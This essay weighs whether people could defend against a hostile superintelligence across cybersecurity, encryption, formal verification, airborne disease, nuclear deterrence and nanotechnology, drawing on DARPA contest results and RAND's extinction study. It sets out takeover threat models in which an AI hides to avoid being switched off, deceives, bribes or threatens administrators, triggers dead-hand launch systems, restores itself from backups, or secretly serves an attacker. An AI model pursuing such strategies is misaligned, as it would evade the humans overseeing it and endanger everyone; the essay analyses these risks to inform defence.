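Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attacker and defender both put in more effort. In their model, a system has a fixed stock of N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D of them, also at random. On average, the number of flaws the attacker can still use is

A × (N − D) / N,

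because the defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of all the flaws, and therefore the same share of the ones the attacker found.

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10 at random, the attacker can use about nine, because the defender is likely to have repaired only one of the flaws the attacker found. If each finds 50, the attacker can use about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about nine, because the defender has repaired most of the flaws. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

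Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever defenders can hold any point they cover fully and can eventually cover every point. Missile defence probably doesn't work that way. If each missile faces one interceptor that hits 80 per cent of the time, then on average two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors therefore keeps increasing the number of missiles that get through, unless the interceptors can become dense enough to stop them all.

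Real systems have far more than 100 flaws. If a system has a million flaws and each side finds 1,000, the attacker keeps 999 of its finds. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center makes the same point about very complex systems, but adds that well-organised developers can check for common errors before release. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation studied a stockpile of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered only about 6 per cent of them within a year. Software was evidently still in the part of the curve where extra searching helps attackers at that time.

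The average number of open flaws can also make the defender look safer than it is, since an attacker may need only one. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the defender misses one, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker has found it.

### When the attacker searches better

A superintelligence would presumably find more flaws than people could. How much that matters depends partly on whether both sides tend to find the same ones. In the last column of this table, the weaker searcher finds no flaws that the stronger one misses.

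| Attacker finds | Defender repairs | Open flaws, independent searches | Open flaws, overlapping searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 | 0 |
| 90 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might overlap more than human experts do, which would favour defenders. The table shows that overlap helps defenders greatly against an equal but hardly at all against a much better searcher.

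The bottom row is more encouraging for people than it looks. Once the attacker has found every flaw, being cleverer no longer helps it, and each repair permanently removes a flaw it could use. If the number of flaws really is finite, the outcome depends less and less on the attacker's intelligence and more on the defenders' thoroughness.

The weaker side can also win as the attacker. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a superior AI that has blocked a million methods of attack and an inferior one that tries only a thousand. If any of the thousand is not among the million, the inferior AI gets in. If the blocked methods make up 99.9 per cent of all that exist, and the thousand are drawn at random from all existing methods, the inferior AI has a 63 per cent chance of getting in.

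A hostile AI has to run on computers, so it would have to defend them against human attackers. It would be better than people at securing its software, but people would need only one method of attack that it had missed, and enough time and secrecy to find it.

### New code and old machines

The model leaves out new flaws, and programmers add them all the time. Suppose they add 20 a month, and defenders find and repair half of the existing ones each month. The number of flaws settles at about 40 just before each month's search. If defenders repaired only a tenth, it would settle at 200. Even if they repaired every flaw each month, programmers would add 20 more by the next search.

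Defenders can avoid this by searching for flaws before they release the code. The security expert Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron imagine AI that finds and repairs flaws as an ordinary step in writing software, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025). But Lohn points out that AI also helps people write more code, which gives defenders more to protect.

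A patch protects only the machines that have it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in English hospitals. NotPetya used it in June and caused more than $10 billion in damage. Defenders had noticed the flaw, understood it and written a patch before either attack, but the attacks still succeeded because so many machines didn't have the patch yet.

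Patching is still slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* (2025) quotes an official at ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, who said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, while other sectors take 60 to 90. In the earlier model of exposure, if a new attack appeared every 60 days and each took 491 days to close, about eight would be open at any moment.

Attackers have become faster. Anyone who compares the code before and after a patch can see where the flaw was. Schneier and his co-authors mention a research team that used AI to reproduce hundreds of known flaws quickly and easily from public information. They conclude that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw becomes known.

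There are good reasons for some of the delay in patching. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, by Steve Newman, lists forgotten machines, manufacturers that have gone out of business, and medical devices that regulations make hard to update. Administrators also have to test patches, because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers worldwide and grounded flights. AI could speed up the testing, which Lohn thinks would help defenders more than writing patches faster.

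Other defenders make mistakes. Newman recalls that in 2017, anyone on the internet could get into a sensitive system at the credit-reporting company Equifax by typing "admin" as both username and password. Searching the code for flaws would not have fixed that. Organisations like this have relied partly on a shortage of skilled attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could make up for that shortage and lead to far more attacks.

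### DARPA's contest

The best-documented test of AI as a defender is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA finished in August 2025. Each of the seven finalists had built a system to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by organisers, competitors and others, reports that the final ran for about 143 hours and that each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

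The organisers planted 63 flaws, mostly modelled on old ones. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, for example by crashing the program. A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Patches earned up to six points and triggering inputs up to two, with more points for earlier submissions.

Every team used fuzzing, which runs a program on many unusual inputs until something goes wrong. Most teams also had language models write inputs to reach the less accessible parts of a program, or read the code for suspicious passages. The two methods helped each other, since even a language model's failed guess could give the fuzzer a good starting point.

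DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results for all seven teams. Many accounts still use an earlier count of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA has corrected. The split between programming languages comes from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws, out of 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws in C programs | 6 | 0 |
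| Real flaws in Java programs | 12 | 11 |

The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each successful task cost about $152. Computing and language models cost $359,000 in total for 54 million lines of code, or less than a cent a line. Teams found 86 per cent of the planted flaws in the final and patched 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. The two contests used different programs and rules, so some of the gain may not be real progress.

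An attacker with the same seven systems would have found the same 54 planted flaws, and the defenders would have left 11 of them unpatched. The defenders were therefore weak at repairing flaws as well as finding them. The teams patched none of the six real flaws in C code, although the maintainers of one program independently found and fixed theirs.

The contest was easier than real defence in some ways. Organisers supplied the test programs that fed inputs into the code, which spared the teams a lot of preparation. Nobody was attacking the teams, and they didn't have to install their patches on anyone's machines. But the systems did well on real software afterwards. DARPA offered the finalists further prizes for using their systems on important programs, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 programs by the time the scheme ended in March 2026.

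### A head start for defenders

Attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, so it matters who gets a better tool first. Newman recommends that developers of a new AI system for finding flaws delay its release until defenders have run it privately on widely used software, fixed what it found and distributed the patches.

In the 100-flaw example, suppose a new tool can find 90 of the flaws and defenders get it before attackers do. If the tool finds the same flaws for everyone and defenders repair all 90 before attackers get it, the attackers will find nothing they can use. If defenders have installed only half the patches by then, 45 of those flaws are still open. The head start therefore has to be long enough for people to install the patches. A period of 60 to 90 days might be enough for most sectors but not for hospitals.

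Developers may not be able to hold a tool back for that long. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that controls on the big companies' models won't work for long, because people can run open models without them. Schneier thinks that having the companies' models report malicious users would gain a few months at best. He also doubts that anyone can build an AI that repairs flaws but can't exploit them, since both take the same knowledge.

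A head start is most useful against human criminals who have to wait for the tool. It also lets defenders fix flaws that a hostile AI could have used later. But an AI stronger than any tool the defenders have could find flaws that their search missed.

### Who has the better position

Searching for flaws is only part of the contest. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that computer networks favour defenders and nine that they favour attackers. From these and a longer list of features of cyber conflict, he worked out 44 ways AI might change it. He doesn't say which side would gain overall, because AI could strengthen and weaken both.

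Defenders design the networks that attackers have to cross. They choose which programs to run and which machines to connect, and they can monitor almost anything. They can also run large AI models beside their own data. An intruder must either use a program small enough to hide or send data to a bigger model elsewhere and risk being caught. This could handicap a superintelligence, which might need far more computing power than it could secretly use on a victim's network.

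Attackers choose the target, the moment and the goal. They can often fail and try again, while defenders have to keep services running and may need permission to shut anything down. Many organisations also use the same few programs, so one flaw can let an attacker into thousands of systems.

Lohn argues both that an attacker must get through every layer of defence and that it needs to succeed only once. These arguments are compatible because the first concerns a single attempt and the second concerns repeated attempts. Suppose a network has three independent layers, and an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each. It gets through all three only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if it can make 25 independent attempts, or try 25 similar networks, it has about an even chance of getting in at least once. Layers help most when a failed attempt alerts the defenders and they change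 something before the next one.

Defenders also benefit from attackers' fear of retaliation or arrest. Newman thinks this fear, more than good security, explains why attacks on power grids and water systems are so rare. He calls the result a "cyberattack overhang", because the weaknesses are already there for anyone willing to use them. A hostile AI that was still hiding might be cautious too, since discovery could get it switched off. Once it no longer feared being switched off, we could not predict its behaviour from the rarity of past attacks.

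Defenders can also limit what an intruder could achieve by keeping backups offline, counting votes on paper and leaving the most dangerous machines unconnected. These precautions work even against attacks that nobody has foreseen, because they don't depend on finding the flaw. Lohn worries that AI will gradually remove these safeguards. Nobody can take over a hijacked car by hand if it has no steering wheel, and staff who never run a plant manually will forget how.

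### What encryption guarantees

Unlike the defences discussed so far, some kinds of encryption will withstand any attacker, however clever, at least within limits that mathematicians can state exactly.

The strongest cipher is the one-time pad. The sender combines each letter of a message with a random letter from a secret key as long as the message, and never uses that key again. For a five-letter message, there are 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, possible keys. Each turns the encrypted text into a different five-letter string. An eavesdropper who tried them all would find "north" and "south" among the results, with nothing to show which was right. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved that no method of attack can do better, so a superintelligence would have no advantage in decrypting the message.

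People who use a one-time pad are less reliable than the pad itself. During the Second World War, Soviet officials issued some key pages twice, and American codebreakers eventually used the duplicates to read all or part of about 3,000 messages. The pad is also inconvenient because both sides must exchange a huge amount of secret key in advance.

Everyday encryption uses short keys instead. A common standard, AES-256, has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷. A trillion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need around 10⁴⁵ years to find the right one. No amount of intelligence would make guessing a random key much faster. But an attacker might find a mathematical shortcut that avoids guessing, and nobody has proved that none exists. Cryptographers trust AES because experts have looked for such a shortcut for more than 25 years without finding a practical one. This is good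 evidence that human experts won't find one, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence wouldn't.

Other widely used systems are more vulnerable, because mathematicians already know how a large quantum computer could break them. The United States published standards for replacements in 2024, but organisations still have to install them.

Encryption protects a message only while it is encrypted. An AI that controlled the reader's phone could see the decrypted message without breaking the cipher.

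### What proofs about software guarantee

Software can also be formally verified, which means that people write down exactly what a program should do and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. A complete proof covers every possible input, including those no attacker has thought of. Unlike a search for flaws, such a proof doesn't become less reliable against a cleverer attacker.

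In 2009 Australian researchers finished such a proof for seL4, a small program that controls which other programs can use a computer's memory and devices. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Six years later, DARPA invited professional hackers to take over an unmanned helicopter that used seL4, and gave them access to part of its computer system. They couldn't break out of that part to interfere with the flight.

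At the same rate, a proof for an operating system with 30 million lines would take about 69,000 person-years. OpenAI's machine-checked proofs in mathematics suggest that AI might greatly reduce that effort. Newman calls formal verification of complex systems impractical today, but thinks AI could eventually make it practical and shift the balance towards defence. Lohn expects that provably secure systems would leave even a superhuman attacker with fewer ways in. The prospect of such systems is the best support for Buterin's confidence about software, though it depends on people replacing a great deal of old code in time.

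As with the proof about the lock, a mistake in the description can make a valid proof useless. Suppose a bank proves that its software moves money only when a customer asks. If the description counts anyone with the right password as the customer, a thief with a stolen password can empty the account even though the proof is valid.

Attackers can also learn secrets from things the proof leaves out, such as how long a program takes. Suppose a program always gives the right answer when it checks an eight-letter password, but it checks one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can find the letters one by one. That takes at most 8 × 26, or 208, guesses, while trying every possible password would take about 209 billion.

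The computer may not behave as the proof assumes. In 2018 researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak secrets because they start some work before determining whether it is needed, a design engineers had used for decades. A superintelligence might discover other physical effects that nobody has thought to include in a proof, much as the physics of the air conditioner would have surprised people in the eleventh century. In the 100-flaw example, the attacker would then find flaws outside the 100.

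An AI would probably find it easier to attack a system through people than through physics. An administrator has permission to change a system, so an AI that deceives, bribes or threatens one can get in without breaking any software. Organisations can require two people to approve important changes. If an AI had a 10 per cent chance of winning over each person, and the two decided independently, it would win over both only 1 per cent of the time. But if it tried this at 1,000 organisations, it could expect to get into about ten.

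## Pathogens, nuclear retaliation and unknown weapons

Some contests depend less on which side is cleverer than on physical facts, such as how air moves through a room or how far sound carries in seawater. An air filter, for example, can't be deceived the way a network administrator might be. People who doubt that a superintelligence would win often cite disease and nuclear war as contests of this kind. Their critics reply that the AI might use a weapon nobody has thought of.

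### Defences that work on any germ

Buterin's answer to the biological attack in *AI 2027* begins with cleaning the air in buildings. Filters catch particles of a given size, whatever they are. UVC, a short-wave ultraviolet light, damages genetic material, which every virus and bacterium contains. People who have already installed filters and UVC lamps therefore get some protection even from an attack they haven't noticed or don't understand.

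If an infected person breathes out E germs an hour into a room of volume V, and ventilation replaces the air n times an hour, the concentration of germs settles at about

E / (nV).

Filters and lamps have the same effect as increasing n, the number of air changes an hour. In an office with two air changes an hour, adding equipment equivalent to six more cuts the concentration to a quarter.

The engineer William Wells tested ultraviolet lamps in Philadelphia schools around 1940. During a measles epidemic, about 13 per cent of the non-immune children in classrooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later trials elsewhere were less successful, probably because the children also met on school buses and at home.

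Buterin guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4. He expects instant testing to cut it by a factor of 3, because infected people would know to stay away from others. He expects a further factor of 1.5 from a simple boost to the immune defences of the airways. Multiplied together, these come to 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

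Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others on average if nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out only when that number falls below one. An 18-fold cut in transmission would lower it to between 0.7 and 1, so the outbreak would shrink or roughly hold steady. A tenfold cut would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would keep spreading. Buterin's claim about measles therefore holds only at the upper end of his range, and only if the equipment is almost everywhere. If only half of all transmission happened in treated buildings, the fourfold cut would shrink to 1.6-fold and the total cut from 18-fold to about 7-fold.

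An attacker could also infect many people directly. If each case leads to an average of R others, and R is below one, each initial infection produces an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself. With R at 0.5, an attack that infected 1,000 people directly would end with about 2,000 cases. That would be a disaster for those people, but the attacker would have had to infect about half of them directly instead of relying mainly on the disease to spread.

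Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). He thinks neither could produce the sudden, clean victory described in *AI 2027*.

### Warning times and vaccines

Standard PCR tests look for known genetic sequences, so they can miss a new germ. Sequencing machines can read all the genetic material in a sample of air or sewage, and software can pick out sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common. Buterin thinks that if enough places did this, a disease without symptoms could hardly spread worldwide unnoticed. This monitoring should also reveal the germs described in *AI 2027*.

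Suppose infections double every three days, and monitoring detects the disease when one person in a thousand is infected. If nothing slowed the disease, it would reach nearly everyone after about ten more doublings, or 30 days. Monitoring that was a thousand times more sensitive would detect it about 30 days earlier.

Nobody has ever produced a new vaccine within the 60 days of warning in the example. Scientists in China published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain began vaccinating the public with a similar vaccine in December, and by the middle of 2021 most of the world's people hadn't had a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to get from a new threat to a usable vaccine in 100 days, which is still longer than the warning in the example.

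Better AI would save little design time, because the design took only days. Most of the delay came from trials, manufacture and delivery. Buterin imagines shortening these steps with a wearable device that prints protective medicines and injects them immediately. But a device that injects whatever its software specifies would be a very attractive target for a hostile AI.

Filters and lamps avoid the wait for a vaccine only if people install them beforehand. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings. Fitting 10,000 a day would take about 19 months, not counting homes. Good masks are a useful stopgap because people can store them for years and put them on within minutes. Like filters, they don't require anyone to identify the germ first.

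### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician analysed how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the three scenarios simulations, but Vermeer describes something closer to a desk study.

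- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. People live in too many places to target, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.
- **Disease.** The team considered this a plausible route to extinction. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.
- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. An AI could in principle make the planet uninhabitable by deliberately changing the atmosphere, but it would have to hide a huge industrial effort from international monitors.

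The study's optimism rests on the size and geographic spread of the human population. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a city of a million would have only about 100 people left, with nobody to run the waterworks. Remote communities that the disease never reached would probably matter more to recovery than these scattered survivors.

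Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt that goal, control the physical systems involved, both get people to help it and hide what it was doing, and be able to keep running after people were gone. They think someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

Causing human extinction is harder than defeating humanity, though. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. RAND's findings are therefore reassuring about sudden extermination but much less so about a takeover.

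### Why retaliation is hard to prevent

Nuclear weapons let a weak country hurt a much stronger one without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. Its safety depends on being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack, which is called a second strike.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a superintelligent rival would struggle to take this ability away, because it would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly every weapon or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived.

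A disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose an attacker has 200 targets and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each target, that rises to 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five of retaliation.

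The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys and disconnecting launch systems from outside networks. Generals can choose between plans by tossing a coin in a private room. However intelligent the attacker is, it can't predict the toss without detailed information about the coin, which it won't have.

A perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough either, because bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is already developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, partly in response to American missile defences.

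Fearon admits that he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and the people who run its weapons. He considers near-universal mind control fanciful, and adds that if it existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems. But a hostile AI might not need anything so extreme, since persuading one president to hesitate for an hour at a critical moment could be enough.

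### Submarines and mobile launchers

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach a similar conclusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but the sea distorts it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

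AI could search for submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors and detecting patterns that human analysts miss. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. An attacker has to find every submarine at about the same time, because a single one that it misses may carry as many as 200 warheads.

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. The trucks are easier to find than submarines, and AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them. But the defender can hide them under netting, move them at night and build dummies. None of this requires advanced AI, so a country could fall far behind in AI and still protect its missiles.

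Some of these countermeasures are dangerous. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) suggests that frightened governments might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. Both make an accidental war more likely. A hostile AI could also try to trigger a dead hand system.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident if AI improves very quickly, because the attacker might gain an advantage faster than the defender can adapt. American forces became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to make them quieter. A sudden improvement in analysing existing satellite data could be more dangerous than a fleet of new sensors, because other countries might not notice it.

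### The case for a disarming strike

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could make a disarming strike feasible by making military equipment much cheaper. The argument is set in the mid-2030s and doesn't require superintelligence. It assumes that AI can do most programming and office work, and that either the United States or China has a clear lead.

Pimpale accepts that a first strike would miss some weapons, so the attacker would need to shoot down whatever the other side then launched. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 per cent, but would use up all 44 interceptors on 11 warheads. A single submarine could carry as many as 160 warheads, by Pimpale's figures.

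| | Recent or earlier estimate | Pimpale's estimate for the 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| One ground-based interceptor | $70 million | About $3 million |
| Launching one kilogram into low orbit | $1,600 | About $100 |
| One interceptor for use in orbit | $0.9–1.5 million | About $100,000 |
| Interceptors in orbit | None | About 100,000 |
| Total cost of those in orbit | – | About $20 billion |

Half of the $20 billion is for launches and half is for the interceptors, which weigh about a tonne each. Without either saving, the same 100,000 interceptors would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion. That is less than half of America's annual defence spending, so the plan doesn't depend entirely on AI lowering costs. But these figures look low. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an orbital system able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion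 and $542 billion over 20 years. Its estimate includes replacing interceptors as they fall out of orbit, while Pimpale's covers only the first set.

The interceptors could also stop fewer missiles than their number suggests, because most would be on the wrong side of the Earth when a missile took off. Pimpale assumes that 10,000 are needed in orbit for each missile launched from the same place, so 100,000 could stop ten. A submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles and can fire about one a minute. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the same subject, gives a lower figure of 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile, but many times more for faster missiles. Pimpale relies on cheap ground-based interceptors to stop the missiles that get past those in orbit.

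The plan's biggest weakness is probably how long it takes. Pimpale allows the attacker three to five years to build its defences, and nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The defender could meanwhile build more warheads, and could put up nets and dummy trucks within months. Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI would answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent another. But in the earlier model of exposure, deployment mattered more than invention once both sides could invent quickly, and here the defender has simpler things to deploy.

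*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that this only gains time. China could probably use that time to improve its own AI and keep its deterrent. Russia, which has almost no AI industry, might remain safe from invasion for years but become so poor and weak by comparison that its nuclear weapons could not preserve its position.

### Deterring an AI that has no cities

These arguments are about countries that have AI. Pimpale's attackers are the United States and China, and Fearon says he has no considered views on AI that threatens people independently. Unlike a government, a hostile AI would not risk losing its own cities by attempting a first strike.

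A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI could disperse its hardware and restore lost copies from backups. It might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side to eliminate its enemies, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild. The essay's author largely agrees, and adds that attackers who can rebuild and care mainly about the distant future need a much smaller lead before an attack is worthwhile.

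Such a loss would matter less if the AI could recover quickly. If its industry doubled every year, losing 99 per cent would set it back less than seven years. That delay might matter little to an AI with no surviving rivals, but one that had to fight the survivors or compete with another AI could lose everything in that time.

An AI needs power stations, data centres, chip factories and something to repair them. A backup on a disk can't do anything until somebody runs it. At first, an AI would depend on human technicians for almost all of this, so a nuclear war would probably cripple it too. The threat of one would deter it much less once it had its own robots and scattered power supplies. Deterrence would therefore work best early on, but that is also when a hostile AI would be most likely to hide, and people can't deter an enemy they don't know about.

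The threat might also be hard to believe, because many of the data centres would be in the countries that owned the missiles, and a government would have to threaten its own territory. People could attack computers and power lines in less destructive ways, which RAND has studied separately, but these attacks would also harm the AI less.

Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win, even with a weaker army. This helps North Korea against the United States. Against an AI that could restore itself from backups, people might have to back down first.

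An AI would still have good reason to avoid a nuclear war if it wanted existing factories intact or wasn't sure its backups would survive. But the seventy years in which deterrence has worked are evidence about human leaders, who wanted to stay alive and had families in the cities at risk.

### Why nanotechnology keeps coming up

An AI without factories would be in a weak position, and stories of AI takeover often use nanotechnology to remove that weakness. In this debate, nanotechnology usually means microscopic machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. If one gram of such machines doubled every day, it would weigh about a thousand tonnes after 30 days.

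Supporters also argue that physics allows something like self-replicating nanotechnology, because bacteria are microscopic machines that copy themselves from common materials. Yudkowsky has used nanotechnology as an example of the least a superintelligence could do, because he assumes it would find something better.

Sceptics doubt that engineers could go far beyond what living cells do. In 2001 the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and sticky to put single atoms in place. Drexler replied that enzymes build molecules without fingers. Enzymes are reasonable evidence for soft, wet machinery like a cell's, but weaker evidence for the hard, diamond-like machines he had in mind.

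In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. Two years later, the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing might become, and recommended experiments to find out. A 2023 review by a physicist who writes as titotal found that experimenters had made very little progress towards building diamond structures this way.

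All three reviews are better evidence that nanotechnology is far off for human researchers than that it is impossible. But they do suggest that the missing knowledge has to come from experiments. An AI could choose its experiments better than people do, but it would still need a laboratory, and probably a lot of time in one. Christiano argued in 2022 that weaker AIs would probably have advanced human technology before such an AI existed.

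### Weapons that nobody can describe

If somebody shows that nanotechnology wouldn't work, a supporter of the standard reply can say that the AI would use something else. This claim is hard to refute and has some historical support. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon after reading about the speech, and an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima less than twelve years later.

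Fearon calls the unrestricted version of this argument "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. (He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean everything from today's AI to superintelligence.) Each time a defender answers one threat, somebody imagines an AI that can get around the answer. Fearon says that if we allow every ability consistent with physics, there are infinitely many threats and no way to protect against them. The only sensible policy would then be to destroy all work on AI immediately, by force if necessary.

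Some people who fear superintelligence would accept much of that conclusion and want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. An argument isn't wrong just because it leads to a drastic policy. Fearon's objection that the argument leaves defenders with nothing to plan for is stronger.

For an unknown weapon to win a war, physics has to allow it, the AI has to discover it, and the AI has to build and use it before people stop the AI. If each of these three steps has a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it have succeeded, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 73 per cent. This estimate doesn't require knowing what the weapon is, but it has to account for the materials, laboratory and time the AI would need. Even the atomic bomb, which surprised almost everybody, needed enormous factories and thousands of tonnes of uranium ore.

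Several unknown weapons might be possible, and the AI needs only one. But Buterin's defenders might also find protections that nobody can describe today, just as the chemists of 1900 could not have described antibiotics. The better inventor would presumably find more unknown inventions, so this possibility helps the defenders only if they have AI that can search for new protections about as well as the attacker can search for new weapons.

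## Whether the defenders could rely on AI of their own

A search for protections that nobody can describe today would need capable AI, and so would most of the other defences that optimists propose. People could rely on such an AI only if four things were true:

- They had access to it, including after the attack began.
- It wasn't too far behind the attacker in ability.
- It was loyal, so it gave them its best work and didn't secretly serve the attacker or itself.
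- Laws, governments and the owners of machines gave it permission to act.

These requirements conflict. A company that rushes to catch up with a rival has less time to make its AI loyal, and the more people allow an AI to do, the more damage it can cause if it is disloyal.

### Access

Some defenders have already had good access to AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws by itself, and let selected partners use it before the public could. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model came out. Disclosed flaws still have to be repaired, but the defenders clearly had a tool that worked.

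The company that owns a model decides who gets this kind of access and can revoke it. A hostile AI that had gained control of the company or its data centres could also revoke it. Access to open models is harder to take away, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. But open models are less capable than the best closed ones, so people who depend on them start further behind.

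### How close the leading models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders between then and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of the changes of leader fall within the margin of error, so the real leads were probably a bit longer.

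| Comparison | Typical gap | Period |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model and the one that overtakes it | About 7 weeks | February 2024 to June 2026 |
| The best closed model and the best open one | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter count | January to May 2026 |
| The best American model and the best Chinese one | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | From 2023 |

The last row also comes from Epoch AI. Its figure of four months for open models is generous, because Epoch AI treats an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took more than eight months to close. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the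 gap by almost a factor of two.

Kokotajlo thought a six-month gap would probably be too large to survive and was more hopeful about a three-month one. By that standard, the leading companies are close enough to defend against each other's AIs, but people who had only open models would probably be too far behind.

### Leads that nobody can see

These figures compare models that outsiders have been able to test. They reveal nothing about a system that is improving itself in secret.

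Companies already hold back some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The model that wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, for example, had not been released when they appeared. Rivals keep up with each other partly because they can test a new model as soon as it comes out, hire people who worked on it and train their own models on its answers. They can learn much less from a system that is kept secret.

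The gaps in the table would also matter more if research sped up. If research moved ten times faster, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of progress at today's rate, and a four-month lead more than three years.

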